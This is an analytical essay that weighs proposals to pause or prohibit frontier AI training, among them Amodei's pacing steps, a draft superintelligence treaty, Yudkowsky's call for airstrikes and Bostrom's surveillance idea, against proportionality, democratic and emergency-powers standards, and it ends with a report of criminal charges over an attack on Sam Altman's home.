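Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for an actual slowdown, though companies would go on training new models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access, check that it follows its own safety rules and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Governments would help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, which he admits is much harder. He hopes to gain a year or two, and wants tighter controls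 on chip sales so that China can't use the time to overtake.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if developers did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write safety rules strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter did not specify what should happen if the rules weren't ready after six months.

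The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence has no time limit. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, so the burden of proof would fall on those who wanted to lift it, whereas a six-month pause would end unless someone made a case for extending it. The statement is only one sentence long and doesn't cover enforcement.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, fill that gap with a complete draft treaty. The United States and China would run it together, and each could veto decisions. The treaty sorts training runs by the number of calculations they use:

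- Below 10^22, anyone could train a model freely.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run on site, and developers could use only methods from an approved list.
- Above 10^24, training would be illegal, apart from exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

The proposed upper limit on training calculations is low. A Chinese company used about three times that many to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art at the time of the proposal. Under the limit, people could keep using existing models but not train them much further.

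Owners would have 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to a declared site open to inspectors. If the United States and China both agreed to inspect a suspicious site, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. The treaty would also forbid research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last decades.

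If a country cheated or stayed outside the treaty, the members would normally start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its facilities, if this was "necessary and proportionate". They would have to state publicly what they were attacking and stop once the danger had passed. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and the members could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

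Yudkowsky had outlined this measure in a March 2023 essay for Time, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large training runs, though he did not propose a nuclear first strike.

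Some readers read the essay as encouraging individuals to attack AI companies. Yudkowsky replied that he meant lawful force by states enforcing a treaty, which a country can foresee and avoid by following the rules. He said violence by individuals would achieve nothing because it couldn't stop AI development worldwide.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) contains the most extreme measure, though the paper concerns technology in general. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery, for example, civilisation would need preventive policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt, and a world order strong enough to restrain states. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones,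 while software analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He does not recommend building this system now, and he warns that a tyrant could misuse it, but he argues that the case for it gets stronger the more likely it is that the urn holds a black ball.

### Five tests

The same five questions apply to each of these measures. Would it work? Would something milder be enough? Are the measure's drawbacks in proportion to the danger? Could people undo it? What new dangers would it create?

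Courts in Germany, Canada and elsewhere use something close to the first three when a government restricts a right. They define "necessary" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech. However real the danger is, a measure is unnecessary if a less restrictive one would achieve the aim equally well. A measure can also be effective and necessary but still disproportionate. In a textbook example, a disabled man can stop a boy from stealing his apples only by shooting him, which would be disproportionate because the boy's life matters more than the apples.

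Just-war theory, which concerns when war is morally permissible, has similar requirements. Among other things, a state needs a just cause and a reasonable chance of success, and it must have exhausted the alternatives and not do more harm than it prevents. It is harder to say when a state may strike first. The United Nations Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept a strike against an attack that is about to happen. They often cite the American statesman Daniel Webster, who wrote in 1841 that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means".

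Scher and colleagues rely on the same article of the Charter, and argue that states may have to act first because the danger develops so quickly. But a data centre that might produce a dangerous system in a year or two falls far short of the imminence Webster's formula requires, and its owners may not intend to harm anyone. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 because it feared Iraq would eventually build a bomb, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. A treaty could change what its members agree to tolerate from each other, but it couldn't remove the rights of countries that never signed.

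A court would probably consider the last two tests, on reversibility and new dangers, when weighing a measure's drawbacks. They deserve separate attention because a government acting on such uncertain evidence has a good chance of being wrong, and will then need to reverse the measure.

Two of the measures show how the tests work. One is a pause in which the United States, China and most other countries stop large training runs and inspect each other's chips. The other is a public threat to bomb the data centres of a nuclear-armed state that refuses to stop.

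### Would it work?

The most common objection to a pause is that careful developers would lose their lead to less careful ones. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) compared the companies to the two prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, who would both be better off cooperating but who each gain by betraying the other. Scher and colleagues accept this objection when only one country pauses. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years.

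They reply that this is a reason to stop together. The competitors' beliefs about superintelligence also matter. A government will be tempted to cheat if it expects superintelligence to bring it dominance, with a 10% chance of disaster, but not if it thinks disaster is nearly certain, because then it gains nothing by getting there first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, so if the United States rushes, it could create the rival it is trying to beat.

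But neither government has agreed yet. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected even Amodei's slowdown, and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, but expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger. Their technical expertise gives them no special authority on this political prediction.

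The next objection is that countries would cheat. Scher and colleagues answer that frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity. Small hoards are a minor problem at first. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 calculations a second, so even at full speed they would need

10^24 / (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds

or two years, to reach the treaty's upper limit. But training methods have been improving so fast that the calculations needed for a given level of ability fall to about a third each year. After two more years of this, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in under three months. That is why the treaty restricts research as well as chips.

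Inspectors would find research much harder to check. Scher and colleagues put the number of researchers at top AI companies at around 5,000, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. They also want governments to offer asylum to whistleblowers. But they admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers might develop a completely different kind of AI without anyone noticing.

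Existing chips raise a third objection. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, not on their share of the total, so they reject the view that existing chips hardly matter because new ones will soon outnumber them. A state that hid 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 calculations, a hundred times the limit, in about four months at full speed, or eight at a more realistic half speed. Finding hidden chips would take sales records, data on electricity use and intelligence work. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, but might soon.

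This makes a good case for counting chips now, whatever one thinks of a pause. It also means that Scher and colleagues' plan may be out of date. They judged that the models of August 2025 were not capable enough to advance AI research much, so inspectors could focus on training and largely leave the use of existing models alone. Since then, METR has attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI. If that is right, a pause would also have to control how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive.

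The threat of force does worse on this test. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the computer virus that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions failed to stop North Korea, which left the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and then tested a bomb in 2006.

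A strike also destroys buildings and machines but leaves the knowledge intact. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Iraq responded to the 1981 raid by starting a secret and more determined weapons programme. A state that expected air strikes could hide its chips underground. Supporters can answer that the threat alone might work. But, as with Russell's ultimatum, the threat has to be believable, and a nuclear-armed government has good reason to doubt that anyone would bomb it.

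### Is anything milder enough?

The legislators behind three of the strongest American state laws on AI safety think laws like theirs are too weak. In a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they call coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. But they ask the companies to arrange it among themselves, which is much closer to Amodei's second step than to a treaty backed by air strikes.

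In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the chance of an AI disaster is not fixed but depends on how carefully developers train, test and, when necessary, hold back their models. If he is right, strict rules for building AI might achieve most of what a ban would. Mowshowitz answers in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that good safeguards mostly suffice for today's systems, but that Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He adds that by racing towards it, the company encourages others to race as well.

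*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a middle course, in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If one model fails, its developer and the others stop the relevant work until they know how to continue safely. The paper cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This would be far less disruptive than a general halt, because developers stop only when there is a specific reason. Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when such abilities will appear. By the time a test detects them, the dangerous system already exists, and governments then have to prevent its theft and control its use.

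How well the tests work is an empirical question, and better tests would weaken the case for a general halt. The halt should also be compared with the next best measure. Suppose the risk is 10% if nothing is done, 2% with careful testing and triggered pauses, and 1% with a halt. The halt then lowers the risk by nine percentage points compared with doing nothing, but by only one compared with testing and pauses. Its supporters have to show that this one point is worth the halt's additional downsides.

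In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare alternatives and rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a global halt, high under light regulation, and in between under a system in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. These ratings are their own judgements, and both work for an institute that has argued for years that the danger is extreme. Someone who trusts ordinary regulation more would rate the options differently.

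With a nuclear-armed state, other countries could try many milder measures, such as cutting off its chip supply, imposing sanctions, or offering it a share in the benefits of supervised AI and a seat on the treaty's council. The draft requires members to try other approaches first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". That exception could make the requirement meaningless, because people who think the world has only a year or two left will regard nearly every situation as time-sensitive.

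### Are the costs in proportion?

Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, because societies take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. That is a strong argument for doing something, but whether the proposed measure is proportionate also depends on its drawbacks. They list several themselves, including delayed benefits, losses on financial markets and the loss of the American lead in AI.

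Delayed cures could be the largest. If each year's delay costs 62 million lives, which assumes that superintelligence would prevent every death, a halt that removed a 10% risk of extinction (800 million expected lives) would stop being worthwhile after

800 million / 62 million ≈ 13 years

which is a problem for people who want it to last decades. If superintelligence would prevent only a quarter of those deaths, the limit rises to about 52 years. The treaty would also still allow specialised AI for medicine, so some of the cures might arrive anyway. How many would is a factual matter that medical researchers can study. Whether a government may let people die now for the sake of a smaller risk to everyone is a moral one.

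For a strike on a nuclear-armed state, the main cost is the chance of nuclear war. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, if nuclear winter is as severe as their models suggest. Let r be the chance that the data centre leads to extinction, f the share of this danger that a strike removes, and n the chance that the strike starts such a war. Counting only people now alive, the strike saves more lives than it costs if

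n × 5 billion < f × r × 8 billion

so n must be less than 1.6 × f × r.

| Chance that the data centre leads to extinction | Highest acceptable chance of nuclear war if the strike removes all the danger | If it removes a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Any | 38% |
| 10% | 16% | 4% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.04% |

The first row shows why Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of extinction, ranks AI above nuclear war. If a strike would reliably prevent extinction, it would leave more people alive even if it were certain to cause a nuclear war. Someone who starts with Hinton's 10% and expects the state to rebuild most of its capacity should refuse to strike if the chance of nuclear war is above 4%. Nobody can measure that chance, and 4% doesn't seem especially high for an attack on Russian or Chinese territory. r and f are also hard to know in advance. A single data centre is unlikely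 to account for all the risk that people attribute to AI, so the lower rows are probably closer to a real case.

The table also depends on values, so two people who agree on every fact about the data centre could still reach opposite verdicts. If each future century is worth as much as the present one and carries a 10% risk of extinction, 80 billion lives are at stake instead of 8 billion. Every limit in the table then rises tenfold, to a maximum of 100%, assuming humanity would recover from a nuclear war. Someone who thinks killing people is worse than failing to save them would set lower limits, because the strike would kill technicians who do not intend to threaten anyone, and perhaps people nearby.

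### Can people undo it?

A pause is reversible in principle, because the chips still work. Supporters say this is its great advantage, because a government that pauses can still build superintelligence later, whereas it couldn't stop a hostile one it had already built. The advantage is real only if the pause can end. The draft treaty has no end date and is reviewed every three years, but changing its main provisions requires both the United States and China to agree. Either country could therefore keep the halt in force after scientists had solved the safety problem. A country could leave, but only on terms that amount to giving up frontier AI. Scher and colleagues want leaving to be hard, because otherwise one departure could restart the race.

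A pause could also end badly. Their treaty allows factories to keep making AI chips under supervision, so there might be many more chips after ten years than at the start. Whoever broke the agreement could then make a large, sudden advance in AI. They considered destroying the chips, which would give other countries more time to react, but decided that this benefit was not clearly worth losing all the chips' safe uses. Far fewer chips would accumulate during a six-month pause, but researchers would also have much less time.

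A government can withdraw a threat, though its next threat will be less convincing. An air strike is irreversible, and the government that was attacked then decides what happens next.

### What new dangers does it create?

Opponents of a pause worry that enforcing it would help tyrants. Governments would keep lists of AI researchers, watch where they work and decide which research is legal. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course carries a far greater risk of tyranny, because a handful of people could end up controlling an obedient superintelligence. They may be right, but in the comparison from earlier the same year, Barnett and Scher rated the risk of a permanent bad regime as "mid" both for a halt and for a world with light regulation. By that estimate, a halt would not clearly reduce the risk.

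The danger would grow if the ban on research failed. Once people could train powerful systems on home computers, inspecting data centres would no longer be enough, and governments would be tempted by something like Bostrom's tags. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring personal computers might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable. A pause would therefore need an agreed limit on surveillance, even if that let some violations through. Researchers can track how quickly home computers become dangerous, but how much freedom to give up for a given amount of safety is again a choice about values.

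Threats of force also create a danger that states will fight because of a mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may badly misjudge each other's strength. Fear of a first strike could also make governments quicker to attack in a crisis. The draft treaty would let states attack on "credible evidence" of forbidden work, but evidence that leaders find credible can be wrong, as American and British evidence of Iraqi weapons was in 2003.

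Two clauses in the draft make such mistakes more likely. Under the first, any unauthorised development beyond the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a company that repeated the training of DeepSeek-V3 could give other countries a legal reason to attack, even though nobody thinks that model could destroy humanity. Under the second, the council reviews each attack afterwards but acts only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a ruling against itself.

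Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high if countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage, and as low under a global halt. The low rating makes sense if nearly every country joins and keeps its word. But the treaty also ultimately relies on force, so the two approaches overlap. Its members would have the means to enforce it against a small country without nuclear weapons. If the United States or China broke the agreement, however, the other would have to choose between attacking a nuclear power and letting the training continue. Inspections could reveal the violation early and leave more time to negotiate, but they could not make that choice safer.

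## Emergency powers and democratic procedure

A government that thinks ordinary politics is too slow, as step 3 of the argument claims, may feel entitled to skip the debates, votes and court hearings that normally limit its power. One common way of gaining public support for this is securitisation, political scientists' term for presenting an issue as an existential threat so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998).

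### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Their account has five parts:

1. Someone with enough standing to get a hearing speaks up, such as a president or a famous scientist.
2. The speaker names something people want to protect, such as their country or the human species.
3. The speaker says that its survival is at stake and that ordinary measures won't save it.
4. An audience accepts this. Depending on the measure, the audience may be voters, members of parliament or allied governments.
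5. The government suspends or breaks its normal rules, and the audience lets it.

Many warnings about AI do not lead an audience to agree to suspend the rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of the "existential threat" from "runaway development of AI without guardrails", according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), but he was asking governments to adopt a model for governing AI, which is hardly an emergency measure. An audience can also reject a warning. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) gives the example of American attempts to describe Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat, which may not persuade European companies that have had good experiences with the hardware.

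The theory is neutral on whether a threat is real. A volcanologist who persuades a town to evacuate also follows the five steps, and the volcano may still erupt. AI warnings can likewise fit the pattern and be true. But Buzan and his co-authors thought it was usually better to keep an issue in ordinary politics, because people find it hard to argue with a government once they accept that survival is at stake.

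Not everyone who warns of disaster asks for exceptional powers. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* examines 25 statements from government agencies, technical organisations and the media, and finds two ways of talking about the danger. Some speakers name specific adversaries, which helps to justify extraordinary measures. Others talk about risks and ask for ordinary regulation to prevent them. The 2023 statement on extinction is closer to the second kind, since it says only that governments should treat the risk as a priority.

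### What governments mean by "safety"

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) studied what happened to the language of danger once officials wrote it into policy. They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the European Union's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program moved through each text 15 words at a time and recorded which terms appeared together.

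Common words often appear together by chance, so Guo and Zhang corrected for this. If P(x) is the share of 15-word windows that contain the word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y, their score is

log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

A score of 0 means that two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and a score of 1 means that they always appear together. Suppose "safety" is in 10% of the windows and "health" is in 5%. By chance, they would appear together in 0.5%. If they actually appear together in 2%, the score is 2 / 5.64, or about 0.35.

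| Texts | Words most closely linked to "safety" | Most influential words in the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Conformity assessment, notified body |
| United States | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Education, employment, finance |
| China | Stability (0.24), testing (0.23) | Generated content, labelling |

They conclude that the three governments use the same words to mean different things. The European Union treats AI as a product that needs a certificate, the United States as an engineering system whose failures each sector has to manage, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes it easier to link AI safety with social order.

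The American result rests on little evidence. The word "safety" occurs only 26 times in those texts. Because the windows overlap, each occurrence of a word falls into about 15 of them, and Guo and Zhang count 15 windows for "robustness" and 15 for "reliability". Each of these two words therefore probably occurs once, and a single sentence could account for both links. The European result is much better supported, because "health" appears in 975 windows, nearly three quarters of which also contain "safety". Biden's order is also a poor guide to current American policy, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

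Guo and Zhang assume that all three governments have securitised AI, but their own findings suggest otherwise, at least if securitisation requires measures outside the normal rules. Certificates, sector rules and content labels are routine administration. China's content controls are strict, but they long predate any worry there about superintelligence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* makes a similar point when it criticises existing rules for dealing piecemeal with matters like privacy and consumer safety and not treating AI as an existential threat. Up to 2025, then, the warnings seem to have led to more regulation but not to emergency rule.

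The study also concludes that governments can't coordinate because they are not governing the same thing. That seems too strong. The United States and China could agree to count chips without agreeing on what "safety" means, just as the Cold War powers counted missiles despite their many other disagreements.

### Urgency as a reason to race

People who want to halt AI say humanity's survival is at stake, while people who want to build it faster often say their country's survival is at stake because a rival will otherwise build it first. Both groups say there is no time for ordinary procedure, so accepting that the matter is urgent does not settle whether a government should halt AI development or speed it up.

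In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, presents superintelligence as a contest between nations. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that telling such a story helps to create the race he claims to describe. It relies on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who thought that states failed to remove the existential threats of the 20th century because appeals to protect the nation won out over appeals to protect humanity. The failure of the Baruch Plan fits his account, but the American and Soviet governments of 1946 also had good reasons to distrust each other, and different language might not have changed that.

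People disagree about whether AI is an existential threat at all, and according to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a journal article that develops Sears's argument, they also disagreed about nuclear weapons when the bomb was new. Speaking for humanity also doesn't settle who should hold the resulting power. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether a policy under that name would safeguard humanity or simply extend power across the globe.

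Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, examine how talk of an AI race weakens safety standards. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr held that experts should estimate how large a risk is, and that society should decide through its representatives how much risk to accept. He considered it a sign of autocracy when experts also decided how much risk was acceptable. During the nuclear arms race, he proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people.

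Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers and many AI safety organisations now invoke a race with China and speculative existential risks to get AI into military systems and infrastructure under looser standards. They cite Vice President JD Vance's remark that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He went on to ask for reliable power plants, which, they point out, are reliable because of safety engineering. A device in the strictest class of industrial safety equipment may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies instead promise in their policies, for instance, that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", but they do not define a catastrophe or say what probability of one is acceptable.

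Their paper groups together people with opposite aims. Yudkowsky and Scher also talk about extinction, but they want to stop the most capable systems, not rush them into weapons. Hinton's 10% over ten years comes to about 10,500 expected deaths a year per million people, over 100 times Starr's limit, so anyone who believed it would have to ask for stricter standards, not looser ones. The risk of extinction supports weaker rules only if one also assumes that a rival will build the dangerous system anyway and that it is safer to get there first. Starr's objection to experts who decide for everyone else is harder to answer, because it applies to those who would halt AI as well as to those who would race to build it.

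### What critics fear

The German jurist Carl Schmitt wrote in 1922 that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. He argued that no law can foresee every emergency, so someone must be able to set the law aside. He joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and in 1934 defended Hitler's killings of political opponents.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, worry that fear of extinction would be the perfect excuse for emergency powers. They point out that Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded American surveillance and detention, only 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their closest precedent for AI is nuclear weapons. The threat of sudden war led the United States to give the president sole authority to order a nuclear attack, and to build an enormous system of official secrecy. Cremer and Kemp doubt that these measures made the country safer.

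They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for the size and severity of the disaster. This suggests that emergency powers may do harm, but the powers may not have caused the deaths, because governments that take extra powers may also be bad at organising rescues.

Cremer and Kemp direct much of their criticism at the people who study existential risk. Most of these researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, often with money from billionaires, and the field's most influential writers hold unusual views about humanity's long-term future. Cremer and Kemp think such a group should not decide which dangers everyone else must accept, or recommend measures like Bostrom's surveillance system without asking the people who would live under it. They want citizens'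 assemblies to consider these proposals first.

Democratic procedure could still lead to strict limits on AI companies. Cremer and Kemp complain that researchers too rarely consider bans and moratoriums, and they expect ordinary citizens to be more cautious than governments. They may be right about AI. According to the essay on AI fears in the Winter 2025 edition of New Humanist, four in five Americans supported a 2024 Californian bill on catastrophic AI risks, but industry lobbying helped to defeat it. Voters can also support harsh measures when they are frightened, though, and elections often correct mistakes late, as when India's voters removed Gandhi only after the sterilisations.

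The same New Humanist essay describes AI fears in terms of moral panic, in which members of an elite stir up alarm about a villain and legislators hurry to show that they are acting. "Panics fade, but laws linger," it warns. It praises the EU's AI Act for its public votes and clear rules, but says it should have had a sunset clause, which would end the law on a set date unless legislators renewed it, whereas the Act requires only periodic reviews. The essay warns just as firmly against doing too little, and says that companies have weakened rules by lobbying. Some measures are short-lived, though. Biden's executive order lasted 15 months, since a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature.

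*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes a more philosophical objection. It draws on Hannah Arendt, who studied totalitarian government and thought that people will always be a danger to each other. In this view, the only remedy is to keep building public institutions in which people can live together and disagree. The chapter argues that genocidal thinking comes from attempts to end existential risk once and for all by making human beings predictable and controllable.

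That is a wild charge against a treaty on training runs, which is not meant to change what people are. It fits proposals for total surveillance somewhat better. The chapter's more practical warning is that several groups might each declare a different emergency and claim the right to strike first. This could easily happen with AI. One government might seize chips to save humanity from superintelligence, and another might call the seizure an attack on its national survival.

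### Risk without consent

Supporters of strong measures reply that the present situation isn't democratic either. If the warnings are even roughly right, a few companies are exposing everyone to a serious chance of death without anyone having voted for it. In an April 2026 opinion piece for The Progressive, a university student notes that frontier developers wrote their safety frameworks without public input or a democratic mandate. The companies can also change these frameworks alone, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

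This argument is a good reply to anyone who treats leaving the companies alone as neutral. But people don't consent individually to most new technologies, and elected governments have so far allowed this one, which gives the companies some authority. That authority is weaker over people in other countries, who face the same risk and have no vote in the United States. Even if the companies have no right to impose the danger, that wouldn't by itself give a group of worried scientists, or a president acting without the legislature, the right to choose the remedy.

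### Deciding before the emergency

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that people can both think and act fast in an emergency, because they can do much of the thinking beforehand and turn it into habits and rules. Someone trained to resuscitate a stranger, for example, can act at once because others carefully worked out the order of the steps and she has practised it. Scarry's other examples include Switzerland's nuclear shelters and the American constitution's rule that Congress must declare war. She also thinks leaders often invoke an emergency to stop other people from thinking.

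Schmitt would object that the next emergency won't match the plan. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that this is a real difficulty with AI. But a rule can set who may act, for how long and who checks them, even if it can't specify exactly what they should do.

China has gone some way towards such planning. According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from September 2025 sort incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity, and give providers tasks for four phases:

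- prevention and preparedness
- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction

Zhang and colleagues want China to add binding rules for the first two phases. Each developer would say in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Holden Karnofsky called these "if-then commitments". Zhang and colleagues credit him with the point that people can agree to them without agreeing on whether the danger is close. Someone who thinks AI will never be able to design a pandemic virus gives up little by promising to lock down a model that can.

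Such promises do little if companies can ignore them. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the 20 companies that promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks had not done so. Chinese rules still deal mainly with content and ordinary security, and a survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations. A plan also does not limit power by itself. In China, the Communist Party controls both the officials who would declare an emergency and the courts that would review it.

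American states have made more progress on reporting AI incidents than on responding to them. California gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and from January 2027 New York will give them 72 hours to report safety incidents. The 15 days that the student in The Progressive complains about is California's deadline for less urgent cases. His more serious complaint is that no government body has the power to act on the reports. He wants legislators to give the government authority in advance to shut down a dangerous system.

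He also wants bills "on the shelf", ready to pass when a crisis makes that politically possible. This is much riskier than granting a limited power now. Officials had wanted parts of the Patriot Act for years before the attacks gave them the chance to get those parts through Congress. A bill prepared in advance but debated only in a panic gets neither Scarry's kind of forethought nor ordinary deliberation. Barnett and Scher add that an emergency plan has to cover what comes afterwards. Once governments had survived the incident, they would need to change how they govern AI, but they may settle for fixing one fault.

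### Safeguards and their cost in speed

How much time a government has for normal procedure depends on what it is trying to stop. The break-in at Hugging Face was over in less than a week, so a court hearing that took a week would have come too late. A worldwide pause is different, because it takes months to organise and could last for years. Even if Hinton is right that Congress has only about a year, that is eight times as long as it took to pass the Patriot Act. People who say ordinary politics is too slow for a pause often mean that they haven't persuaded a majority, and using emergency powers in that case would bypass the voters.

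For a sudden incident, officials can act first and justify themselves afterwards. American law already allows this in espionage cases. The attorney general can order emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent, but must then apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule for AI might look like this, with periods chosen only for illustration:

| Safeguard | How it could work | Cost in speed |
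|---|---|---|
| Time limit | A shutdown order ends after 30 days | None at first, but a company may simply wait |
| Judicial review | A court examines the order within seven days | None if officials can act first, and days or weeks if they can't |
| Published evidence | Officials publish a summary within two weeks and show a legislative committee the full file | Staff time during the crisis |
| Legislative renewal | The order continues only if the legislature votes for it | None at first, but protection may lapse while legislators argue |

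Someone who expects extinction could accept all four because none of them delays the first shutdown, and someone who considers the fear a panic could accept them because the power ends unless officials can defend it. They would still disagree about how much evidence a court should demand, and neither side's experts are neutral on that question.

Each safeguard can also become a formality. The American surveillance court approves nearly all the requests it receives, and judges who know little about AI might defer to officials in the same way. Published evidence can teach attackers how to repeat an incident, so officials would have to hold some of it back. Outsiders would then face the same problem as readers of METR's report on Anthropic. Time limits fail if the person who holds the power can extend it. American presidents declare national emergencies for a year at a time but can renew them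 on their own, and have kept one concerning Iran going since 1979.

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger form of renewal in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). A simple majority of the legislature could approve emergency powers for the first couple of months. Renewals would then need 60%, then 70%, then 80%, so a smaller and smaller minority could end the emergency. This would work well for a shutdown after an incident, but badly for a halt that its supporters expect to need for decades, because just over a fifth of legislators could end it while the danger was still growing.

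Even ordinary renewal requirements make a long halt hard to sustain. If a legislature has a 95% chance of renewing a measure each year, the chance of 20 renewals in a row is about 36%. Supporters of a long halt may therefore want to make it permanent from the start, which is what their critics fear. A more reasonable course would be to use emergency powers only for the first weeks and to pass anything longer as an ordinary law, with scheduled reviews and no automatic end. Opponents could still repeal the law, but they would have to win a vote.

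## Whether belief in the danger could excuse private violence

Someone who fears extinction from AI and thinks every government will act too late may wonder whether private people are entitled to use force. In April 2026, prosecutors accused a man of trying to kill Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The man had written about extinction from AI.

Lawyers and philosophers distinguish a justification from an excuse. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window to rescue a child from a fire has a justification, because breaking it was the right thing to do. Someone who does wrong while too ill to understand what she is doing may have an excuse. The act is still wrong, but she isn't fully to blame for it.

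### The attack on Altman's home

Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, travelled from Texas to San Francisco to kill Altman, threw a firebomb at his home on 10 April and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. The fire damaged a gate, and nobody was hurt. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). The US Attorney said that he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that it was meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The state charges include two counts of attempted murder and attempted arson of an occupied building (San Francisco District Attorney, *Texas Man Charged With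 Two Counts of Attempted Murder*, 2026). Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Associated Press, 2026).

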